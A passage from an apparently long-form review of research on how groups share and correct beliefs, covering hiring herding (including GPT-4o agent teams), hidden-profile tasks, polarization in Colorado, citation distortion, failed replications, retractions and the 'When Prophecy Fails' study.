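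The cause is early luck. When ten people work alone, they have different lucky streaks, so they end up with different favourites and the hiring stays fairly even overall. If they share everything, they all have the same lucky streak and, like Zollman's doctors, can all stop testing the alternatives.

Simulated managers who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule did this too, so the participants' reasoning errors can't be the whole explanation. Gao and Bai also ran teams of ten agents based on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and these teams were the most extreme. When the agents shared results, about 80 percent of their hires went to one group, although all the groups were equally good. Agents working alone gave each group between 5 and 15 percent of their hires. A later version of the research, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring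 professionals and reports the same pattern among them, which makes the inexperience of online volunteers a less likely explanation.

The managers lost nothing by settling on a favourite, since the others were no better, but the candidates nobody hires would lose. A community that adopts an arbitrary custom in this way may also come to no harm, unless one of the neglected options later improves, because nobody would be trying it. Gao and Bai found that making people explore more, or start with optimistic expectations of every option, reduced the concentration but did not remove it.

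### From strangers to committed members

A few researchers have tried to make the participants in these experiments more like a community. In *A shared identity promotes herding in an information cascade game*, Berger, Feldhaus and Ockenfels (2018) found that people were more inclined to follow the person before them when everyone in the sequence shared a group identity than when identities were mixed. In a similar experiment, guesses from members of a participant's own group made a cascade on the wrong answer more likely and lowered average earnings. Years of shared belief might have a considerably stronger effect than a group identity created in a laboratory, although nobody has shown how the effect grows.

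Shared identity could also be useful up to a point, since people in many urn games copy too little. But it increases copying for a reason unrelated to how much the other person knows.

Friendship might have the opposite effect. Franzen and Mader note that their participants did not know the actors, and that dissent may be harder or more acceptable among friends. The students in the vegetarian cooperatives admitted to close friends that they had broken the rules. So Asch's error rate of about a third is a poor guide to how often members of a church or a party hide what they think. His experiments do show that a few strangers with no power over a person can get her to say something she can see is false.

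The experiments on double counting probably carry over better to real communities. They concern a mistake in reasoning, and belonging to a community doesn't obviously help people work out which of their friends formed their opinions independently. Belonging may make this harder, because members hear the same view from more people, over a longer time, and think well of those people.

The stubbornness Weizsäcker found is much less likely to protect a committed community. The urn players could resist the majority because each had drawn a ball, knew how reliable it was as evidence, and would soon earn or lose money on the guess. Most members of a community have no comparable evidence of their own about many of its central beliefs. They learned the doctrine and the arguments for it from the same people whose agreement now seems to confirm it, so even a member determined to trust her own evidence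 has very little to weigh against the majority's view.

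## Experiments with groups that discuss a question

In most of the copying experiments, people could see one another's answers but not the reasons for them. Discussion lets people share evidence and arguments, which should help. But groups often spend much of their time discussing things everyone already knew, and like-minded people often leave with more extreme opinions.

### Facts that only one person knows

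Joshi's engineers face what psychologists call a hidden profile, in which each person's share of the facts points to a different answer than all the facts combined. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985, in an experiment where students chose between candidates for student president. In some groups, everyone read the same full descriptions. In others, the researchers divided the facts so that the best candidate looked unimpressive to each student, but the group could still identify him by pooling what its members had read.

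Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, give a small example, which works just as well for a panel of three choosing between two job applicants, Priya and Martin:

| | Priya's strengths | Priya's weaknesses | Martin's strengths | Martin's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts all three members know | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Extra facts each member alone knows | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
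| Total for one member | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total for the panel | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If every fact has equal weight, all three members arrive preferring Martin, although Priya is clearly better. For each member, the other two know eight facts that she doesn't, all of which favour Priya. She would rate the applicants equally after hearing two of these facts, and would prefer Priya after hearing a third.

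Groups usually fail these tasks anyway. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. The eight could be a ratio of odds, as is common in meta-analyses of this kind, or a ratio of success rates. If 80 percent of fully informed groups solved a task, about 33 percent of hidden-profile groups would solve it under the first reading and 10 percent under the second.

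Part of the explanation is that a fact known to several people has more chances to come up. If each member of a three-person panel has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to only one member has a 40 percent chance of coming up, and a fact known to all three has a 78 percent chance. In a panel of six, the chance for a fact known to everyone rises to 95 percent, while the chance for a fact known to one member is still 40 percent. This fits the finding that larger groups talk longer and spend more of the discussion on shared information.

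But this can't be the whole explanation. Even at 40 percent, a panel member would hear roughly three of the eight new facts on average, which is just enough to favour Priya. Groups must also be giving new facts too little weight, or deciding before they have heard them. *Quality of group decisions by board members* suggests the second problem, because it finds that groups tend to stay with whichever option most members preferred before they talked. The panel might ask each member's preference, find that all three prefer Martin, and end the discussion.

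Fiedler and colleagues studied how much weight people give to facts they hear more than once. They had 84 people listen alone, with no discussion, to a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The best applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and a weaker one had three of each. The recording repeated some points in slightly different words, so listeners heard a good point about the weaker applicant seven times and about the best applicant six times.

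| | Best applicant's rating (out of 100) | Weaker applicant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 60 | 46 |
| With repetition | 55 | 56 |
| With repetition, and a warning to ignore it | 55 | 60 |

The warning did not help at all. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the repetitions came from a flatmate who wanted to manipulate the decision, but even then the participants made only superficial corrections. People who hear an argument for the fifth time seem to count it again, much as they count an opinion again when one person has taken it from another.

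Researchers design these tasks so that the facts everyone knows are misleading. Outside the laboratory, shared facts will often support the right answer, and it isn't clear how common hidden profiles are. But a community of shared belief seems likely to produce them. Its members have read the same books and can all recite the main arguments for the doctrine, while the evidence against it may consist of small observations that each member has made separately. The students, unlike Joshi's engineers, had no reason to fear speaking up, so a group that removes all penalties for dissent could still fail to combine these observations.

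### Like-minded groups in two Colorado towns

Group polarization is the tendency of people who discuss a question to end up further in the direction they already leaned. Early research was mostly about risk, and its results were rather mixed. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* covers 33 articles and reports an overall shift towards risk.

The best-known political experiment took place in Colorado in 2005. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 citizens met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Sunstein (2009) recalls, for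 example, that the Boulder groups came to favour an international treaty on global warming more strongly, while many people in Colorado Springs went from being fairly neutral about it to opposing it.

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that members of the same group came to hold more extreme and more similar views, even when they stated them anonymously, so they were not just performing for the others.

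If the group members had only averaged their opinions, giving each the same weight, they would have come to agree, but their average opinion would have stayed the same. In Colorado the groups' averages became more extreme, so something besides averaging must have happened in the discussions.

This was a small study, and the groups met only once. Sunstein argues that when a group is cut off from outsiders and learns to discredit them, nothing interrupts polarization as the members keep talking. That may be true, but one meeting can't show whether opinions keep moving at the same rate, level off or drift back. More extreme opinions also aren't necessarily less accurate, and none of the three issues has an agreed answer that could be used to judge the accuracy of either town's opinions.

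### Three explanations of the shift

One explanation is that people in a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the same side. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a policy and one against it. The arguments in favour are all different, but the one against is the same for everyone. When they share what they know, each person has six arguments in favour and still only one against, so they all become more confident. If they started from even odds and each argument doubles the odds for its side, their odds in favour of the policy rise from 2 to 1 (67 percent) before the discussion to 32 to 1 (97 percent) after it.

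This example is the reverse of a hidden profile. When the members pool what they know, they strengthen the view they came with, whereas the panel would have overturned its initial view by pooling. Nobody in the example reasons badly, but the seven arguments, like Joshi's marbles, may not be a fair sample, because the people who know the best arguments against the policy probably live in the other town.

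Another explanation is social comparison. People who think of themselves as good liberals want to be at least as liberal as their friends, so when they find out their friends are further left than they had assumed, they move left too.

The third explanation is that agreement makes people more confident. People who are unsure often choose a moderate position because it seems safer, and when they learn that others agree with them, they feel surer and take a stronger one. Suppose someone chose 7 and learns that everyone else did too. Social comparison gives her no reason to move, since she has nobody to keep up with, but under this explanation she might move to 8 because she feels more confident.

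In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of comparison. They told people what others had chosen on a question, then had some write down arguments about that question and the rest write about a different one. Opinions shifted only in the first group, who had been able to think about why the others might have chosen as they did. But other experimenters found shifts, usually smaller ones, when people learned only where others stood. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Robert Baron and his colleagues later found that people became more confident and more extreme after merely learning that others shared their view, which supports the confidence explanation.

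Juries offer further evidence that arguments matter. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median juror had favoured before the discussion. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that a higher award is easier to argue for. If that is right, a group can drift in one direction because the arguments for it are easier to make, whatever its members wanted at the start.

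The anonymous answers in Colorado are evidence against the simplest form of social comparison, in which people exaggerate to impress those present. A subtler form is still possible, since someone may also want to be a good conservative in her own eyes. In a real community, all three processes probably work together. The confidence explanation is the most worrying for error correction because it requires no new arguments. Members who took their view from the same source can keep reassuring one another indefinitely.

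### Questions with a right answer

Discussion works much better when people can recognise a correct answer once someone explains it. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the E and the 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind it.

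When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle of this kind in 1998, 9 percent of those working alone solved it, compared with about 75 percent of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone, between 38 and 43 percent of them would have done so. So many groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

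Sharing judgements can still lead to worse decisions when people misjudge one another's ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses pairs of people who made joint decisions in a visual task. Pairs with similar visual ability did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with very unequal ability did worse. A group that treats all its members as equally reliable may lose the benefit of having an expert.

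Discussion can also improve numerical estimates. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a 1973 experiment in which talking made estimates more accurate but exchanging written estimates did not, although later studies did find gains from written exchange. It also cites research from 2018 in which small groups that talked produced better estimates than large crowds that had not. The participants reported that giving explicit arguments was an important part of the discussion.

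### Partisans who became more accurate

These puzzles and estimates are politically neutral, and partisans might do worse on questions that embarrass their own side. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, tested this in groups of only Democrats or only Republicans. Members answered factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed while Barack Obama was president, and could revise their answers after seeing those of other members.

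George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual answers became 35 percent more accurate. Democrats' and Republicans' answers also moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's answers.

Some of this would follow from averaging alone. But the averages may also have become more accurate if the most accurate people revised their estimates least, as they did in the earlier experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. If Democrats guess too low and Republicans too high, the most accurate people in each party are usually the ones closest to the other party. When they revise their estimates less than others do, they pull their own party's average towards both the truth and the other party's average.

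The result doesn't contradict the Colorado experiment, because the tasks were very different. The partisans exchanged numbers rather than arguments, their questions had right answers, and, as Becker points out, they were motivated to be accurate. Someone deciding whether to support civil unions has no correct figure to move towards.

The form of the answer may also matter. Becker suggests that groups tend to correct mistaken estimates but may spread mistaken yes-or-no beliefs, because on yes-or-no questions confident people are more accurate only when the majority is already right. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people judged whether news stories were true. Whatever their party, those who saw one another's probability estimates were more likely to revise their answers in the right direction than those who saw only yes-or-no verdicts.

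Even on numerical questions, the benefit isn't guaranteed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and found that the effect depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. So the partisan result is good evidence that like-minded groups can correct factual errors, but not that every such group will, especially one with a dominant leader.

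### Political opinions in a group chat

In Colorado, people talked to others who mostly agreed with them. In a paper published in June 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University examined what people say when they may be in a minority. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), 360 Americans imagined that they had just joined a company and that three colleagues had invited them to an informal chat. The colleagues gave their views on guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools, and asked what the newcomer thought.

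All three colleagues were AI agents, which the researchers had set up to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative, and the participants knew this. A language model, GPT-5.2, scored what each participant had written from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in the conservative chats and −0.56 in the liberal ones. In the second of two experiments, the researchers also asked participants about their ideology beforehand, and after adjusting for it, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38. The participants' own ideology accounted for 22 percent of the variation in what they wrote, and the slant of the chat for 4 percent.

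People mostly gave the answers one would expect from their politics, and the people around them made a modest difference. As with the political questions in Bern, the adjusted gap of 0.5 is between groups pushed in opposite directions, so each push may have moved people by only about 0.25 on a four-point range.

*People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that everyday political talk does not always reflect private belief. That is plausible, but these scores can't establish it, because they measure what people wrote during the chat, and the question about ideology came before it. A participant who sounded more conservative among conservatives may have been polite, or her colleagues may have persuaded her, or she may have been playing the part of a new employee, as the researchers had asked her to. To find out whether her private opinion moved, they would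 need her anonymous views on the same five topics before and after the chat.

The Colorado researchers collected anonymous opinions, and those opinions changed. But that doesn't settle what happened in the chats, because someone who talks with people on her own side has little need to hide her views. A newcomer among three colleagues who disagree with her has more reason to hide hers, even if she knows that they are computer programs and can't harm her career.

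## The published record of science: citations, deaths of leaders and failed replications

Most of the experiments described so far ended within an hour or two, too soon to tell whether a group would eventually correct its errors. Members of a scientific specialty can share beliefs as strongly as members of other communities do, but they also publish dated claims and cite the earlier work they rely on. Researchers can therefore follow one belief through a specialty for years and see what people did when contrary evidence appeared.

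### How a hypothesis about muscle disease became a fact

Many specialists in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. The neurologist Greenberg examined how this belief spread in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He collected the 242 English-language papers in a large medical database that made statements about the claim, along with the 675 citations their authors gave in support.

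Four influential papers contained original data supporting the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

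Over the next 12 years, 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the difference. That laboratory's researchers never cited one of the two again, although they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

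Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data. Meanwhile, review articles multiplied the apparent support. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. Suppose a review cites four data papers, creating four paths. If ten later papers cite the review instead of the data, the number of paths rises to 54 without any new experimental evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all the paths.

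These path counts show how easily a reader could count the same evidence more than once, because citation chains from many different articles led back to the same few experiments. They don't measure how many people believed the claim.

Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One paper had found no β amyloid in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as support, in some cases as confirmation. Another paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later author cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations Greenberg found in support of this point about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing. He found similar distortions in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes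 of Health, and some applicants used them to justify their requests.

Greenberg suggests that this may have been an information cascade, and that many authors didn't know about the critical data because no review mentioned them. Such a cascade should have been as fragile as the farmers', but the belief kept spreading for years after these six papers were published. One difference is that the farmers all saw the new trial, while people can miss a result published in a journal, especially if most of them learn about the subject from reviews.

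Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and it might be. He chose the claim from his own specialty and judged which papers supported it (a colleague checked 17 percent of the text and citations he extracted). We can't tell from one case how common the problem is, but this one shows that a specialty can grow more confident for a decade with very little new evidence, even though its own journals have published contrary evidence.

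### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Studies of scientific revolutions give this idea little support, since established scientists don't seem to accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers do. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found a pattern similar to the one Planck described in ordinary biomedical research.

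The researchers began with 12,935 eminent life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. For each article that one of these "stars" had led in the last five years of life, a computer program found the articles closest to it in content by comparing subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. The researchers treated each such cluster as a small subfield. Because the program did not use citations or collaborations to match articles, they could count papers by people who had never worked with the star.

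They then matched these subfields with those of similar stars who were still alive. One of the dead scientists, Ira Herskowitz, had published an article on yeast in *Science* in 1998. A control for that article was one on hepatitis C from the same journal and year, whose senior author had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. In general, the matched articles had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars' ages differed by no more than five years.

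The comparison matters because activity in a subfield tends to rise and then decline whether or not anyone dies. Suppose outsiders' output falls from 100 papers a year to 90 in the living star's subfield, but only from 100 to 98 in the dead star's. This counts as an increase of about 9 percent, because the method compares 98 with 90.

After a star's death, former collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the star published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that increase at 8.6 percent on average in the 2018 revision of their working paper. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the subfield's papers, so their output would have had to fall by roughly 70 percent to offset that increase. Many of the new authors came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly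 cited.

The researchers found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep competitors out. Most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, and the researchers concluded that the prospect of challenging such a person had deterred outsiders. Entry was lower where the star's close collaborators still held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals. It also seemed lower where the field was tightly knit or had settled on a narrow set of ideas.

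If that is right, a leader can discourage criticism without doing anything to the critics. Evidence of this would also be very hard to find while the leader was alive, because people who never enter a field have no papers rejected or grants refused.

Some newcomers may work on something else because they reasonably expect a brilliant specialist to solve the best problems first. Those problems become available when the specialist dies, so outsiders would publish more papers even if the specialist had welcomed every challenge. Citations also can't be used to tell whether the outsiders corrected any mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues think it unlikely that stars harm science overall, and conclude only that stars tend to keep their dominant positions "a bit too long". Their results may not apply to fields such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work.

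### Error bars that are too short

Physicists usually publish a measurement with an estimate of how far off it might be, so others can check decades later whether that estimate was right. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) found that physicists were often less accurate than they thought. If they judge their uncertainty correctly, only 2 percent of values should lie outside a 98 percent interval. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent did. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14.

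Scientists can share a mistake. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and anyone else who used that value would have made the same error.

The accepted answer can also influence scientists. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a figure 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. Physicists call this a bandwagon effect, and it can happen without any dishonesty. They usually check the apparatus again after a surprising result but have less reason to after an expected one, so they tend to miss faults that push their results towards the accepted value.

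Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, carried out a much larger check, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty:

| | Differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with normally distributed errors | 5% | less than 0.0001% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
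| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The bottom row covers exercises in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as the amount of a chemical in a sample, without knowing the expected value or one another's results. The laboratories can't be copying, yet their results disagree the most. So scientists can underestimate their uncertainty without any social influence.

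Copying may hide this overconfidence. In Bailey's data, physics measurements agreed better when they were published close together, which suggests that shared expectations or methods had influenced them. He found no such pattern in medicine. He thinks large disagreements in physics would probably be even more common without shared expectations. For an outsider judging a group, close agreement can therefore be a reason to ask whether its members knew what they were supposed to find.

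The uncertainties stated for the official values of the physical constants have sometimes been more accurate than those stated for individual measurements. Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, compared the values recommended in 1986 with newer results whose uncertainties were five to seven times smaller. The newer values generally differed from the 1986 values by less than twice the uncertainty stated in 1986. The test covers only four years, but the people who combined the data in 1986 seem to have estimated their uncertainty fairly well.

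### What happens after a failed replication

A replication repeats a published study to see whether it gives the same result. Three large projects replicated experiments from leading journals and again found a significant effect in 39 percent of the psychology experiments, 61 percent of those in economics, and 62 percent of those from *Nature* and *Science*.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 of the original papers. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. After the failures became public, the yearly gap narrowed by only about one citation, a change that could easily be due to chance. Only 12 percent of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

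The finding that unreliable papers get more citations is less secure than it sounds, at least for psychology. The citation gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. An earlier online analysis of 99 psychology papers, *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019), found almost no difference. But its estimate was imprecise, and was consistent with replicable papers getting anywhere from a third fewer citations to 50% more.

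Most other researchers who tested whether a failed replication reduces a paper's citations found little or no effect. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* covers 95 psychology replications and reports little evidence that citations adjusted afterward. Coupé compared replicated studies with thousands of similar ones and found no evidence that failing reduced citations. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimates that citations fell by 5 to 9 percent after a failed replication, relative to papers that replicated successfully, but the difference was not statistically significant.

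*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), which has the largest sample, is more encouraging. It follows 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimates an average citation decline of 14 percent over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. Paul Connor, who worked on the study, told Times Higher Education, in *Papers that fail to replicate 'less likely to be cited'*, that news of a failed replication probably spreads among researchers, and affects what they do, quite gradually.

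These results are more compatible than they seem. A study of fewer than a hundred papers could easily miss a 14 percent decline, especially if it covered only the first few years. Psychologists most likely do respond to failed replications, but weakly and slowly, so a paper that would have had 20 citations a year might get 17.

Citations needn't fall to zero after a failed replication, because the replication can itself be wrong, and people may cite the original for its method or to criticise it. It is more worrying that so few authors mention the failure. In the sample where citations fell by 5 to 9 percent, under 3 percent of articles that cited the original also cited the replication. Someone who has read both studies and still trusts the original could explain why in a sentence.

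In the three projects, researchers had also bet on the results before anyone knew them, and they predicted quite well which experiments would fail. So at least some experts could recognise weak findings that had passed peer review in leading journals, and the betting revealed doubts that readers of those journals could not see. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept less reliable results when they find them interesting, although they can't show this from their data.

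### Why corrections spread less than claims

Retraction is a stronger signal than a failed replication, because the journal withdraws the paper, but researchers often keep citing retracted work too. The American anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben fabricated data in at least 21 articles on pain relief after surgery, and pleaded guilty to fraud in 2010. Journals retracted the articles, but by 2014 researchers were still regularly citing about half of them, and only a quarter of the citing papers clearly said that the work had been retracted.

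In *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor describe this case and offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be stubborn or dishonest. A new finding interests people who have never heard of it, whereas a retraction mostly interests people who already know the finding.

In their model, each person is neutral, believes a false claim, or knows that the claim has been retracted. Two people meet in each round. A believer always passes the claim to a neutral person. Someone who knows about the retraction always corrects a believer but has no reason to mention it to a neutral person.

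Suppose there are 100 people, of whom one believes the claim, one knows about the retraction and 98 are neutral. The claim spreads if the believer meets any of the 98 neutral people, but the retraction spreads only if the believer meets the person who knows about it. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the claim is 98 times as likely to spread in the first round.

If people never stop talking about what they have learned, the retraction eventually reaches every believer. If they lose interest after a while, some believers may never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction. False beliefs end up most common when people stay interested for a moderate length of time, because the claim itself doesn't spread if they lose interest very quickly, and the retraction catches up if they stay interested for long enough.

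A delayed retraction can therefore work better than a prompt one. If the retraction arrives when the other 99 people all believe the claim, 99 of the 4,950 pairs will spread it, so it starts spreading about as fast as the claim did. People will have believed the false claim for longer, but fewer may still believe it at the end.

Retractions also work better in the model when they come from the original source of the claim, because they can spread along the same routes. When a population is split into two groups with very few links between them, a retraction is less effective if it and the claim start in different groups. The retraction tends to stop spreading before it reaches the people who need it, as it might in an epistemic bubble, even though nobody in this model distrusts outsiders as Jill distrusted Ian.

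LaCroix and colleagues suggest adding someone who talks to everyone and never loses interest. In practice, this could mean search engines that show the retraction next to the paper, and journals that check authors' references for retracted work. The researchers caution that their model suits simple claims that people accept on trust. Its scientists also don't care about their reputations, while real ones sometimes go on citing their own retracted papers.

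Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested one implication of the model. If retractions spread best among people who know the original claim, famous papers should be easier to retract than obscure ones. They matched each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations at the time of the retraction. Then they compared citations over the next five years.

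The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it lost afterwards compared with matched papers. More highly cited papers also tended to lose a larger share of the citations they would otherwise have received, although some of those comparisons were not statistically significant and papers with no earlier citations didn't fit the pattern. Retractions of highly cited papers also got more attention online.

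This supports the model, but there is a simpler explanation for much of it. Journalists and bloggers cover retractions of famous papers, which would reduce citations even if scientists never discussed them with one another. The study also didn't directly test the claim about delay. The time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on how much attention a retraction received. Still, if the main result is right, a group's little-known mistakes may be harder to remove than its famous ones.

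### Scientists as their own critics

Most of the people who found these faults were scientists. A neurologist traced the citations in his own specialty, a physicist checked other physicists' error bars, and psychologists repeated their colleagues' experiments. They could do this because scientists publish much of the evidence that might prove them wrong. Even the neglected data on β amyloid were in journals, some published by the laboratory whose claim they weakened. Popper thought this practice made science objective.

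Checking also stops some mistakes early. Bailey mentions that physicists announced very strong evidence for particles that travel faster than light, but the claim did not reach publication. Caution towards surprising results can produce a bandwagon, but it worked well in this case.

We can count only the errors that somebody found, so we can't know from the record what share of all errors scientists correct. A famous 1950s study of a UFO group, now disputed, stood largely uncorrected for decades. Even after someone finds an error, scientists may not correct it. In the β amyloid case, researchers published the problem, and most of their colleagues carried on as before. Unlike the evidence that Joshi's engineers kept to themselves, this evidence was available to anyone who looked, so more openness alone would not have helped much. Some reforms are meant to work earlier, such as registered reports,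 in which reviewers assess a study before anyone collects the data.

Researchers in some fields can also expect better evidence soon. In Bailey's data, the uncertainty of measurements in nuclear and particle physics halves about every 15 years, and a new measurement is typically more precise than the best earlier one. A physicist who doubts a result can therefore often wait for a better instrument. In medicine, however, new studies are typically less precise than the best earlier one, partly because halving the uncertainty can cost almost four times as much. Medical researchers who have settled on a wrong answer may have to reread the evidence they already have, including uncited papers.

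## Field studies of religious groups whose prophecies failed

Groups that predict a catastrophe for a particular day give researchers an unusually clear view of how a community treats evidence against its beliefs, because members can't overlook a failed prediction the way a neurologist can overlook a paper that contradicts her. People who have gone into a fallout shelter to wait for a nuclear war, for example, have to acknowledge that it hasn't started.

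The most famous study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In late 1954 they and several paid observers posed as followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials wrote messages through her hand. She expected a great flood on 21 December and thought flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. When no saucers came, she announced early on the 21st that she had received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves.

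Festinger and his colleagues attributed the rise in conviction and recruiting after a failed prophecy to cognitive dissonance. They thought winning converts eases the discomfort of seeing a belief disproved, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. They expected this rise only under five conditions: members believe deeply, they have done things for the belief that are hard to undo, the prediction is specific, it clearly fails, and the believers have one another's support.

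After a prophecy fails, the group may survive, its members may keep their belief, they may recruit harder, and they may reinterpret the prediction so that it no longer counts as a failure. Any of these can happen without the others, though writers often conflate them. For example, a group might keep meeting for years although none of its members still expects the predicted flood.

### Dorothy Martin's group

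In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed research notes, UFO magazines of the time and Martin's later writings. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were false.

The book describes very little recruiting before December. It says that apparently none of the more than 50 editors and publishers who received an announcement of the flood in August published it. But the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and ran a sequel in October. In April and May, Martin had recorded messages from aliens telling her to look for followers and "spread the news". She also clashed with the police over her work with high-school students. The researchers' own notes from before the flood date describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to convince five teenage boys that they were among the 144,000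 people who would be saved.

Kelly also found that the book treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed an earlier appointment, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the group's new energy.

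The group broke up soon after the failure. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers as "Sister Thedra", but the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled neither describe the failed prediction nor promote the message that explained it away. Her most important followers in 1954, Charles and Lillian Laughead, went on writing and speaking about aliens. Kelly found no record that they either formally recanted or tried to spread belief in the flood.

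The researchers had also influenced the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had just lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead gave a long speech about everything he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened and began to write, and she then produced the message that God had spared the world.

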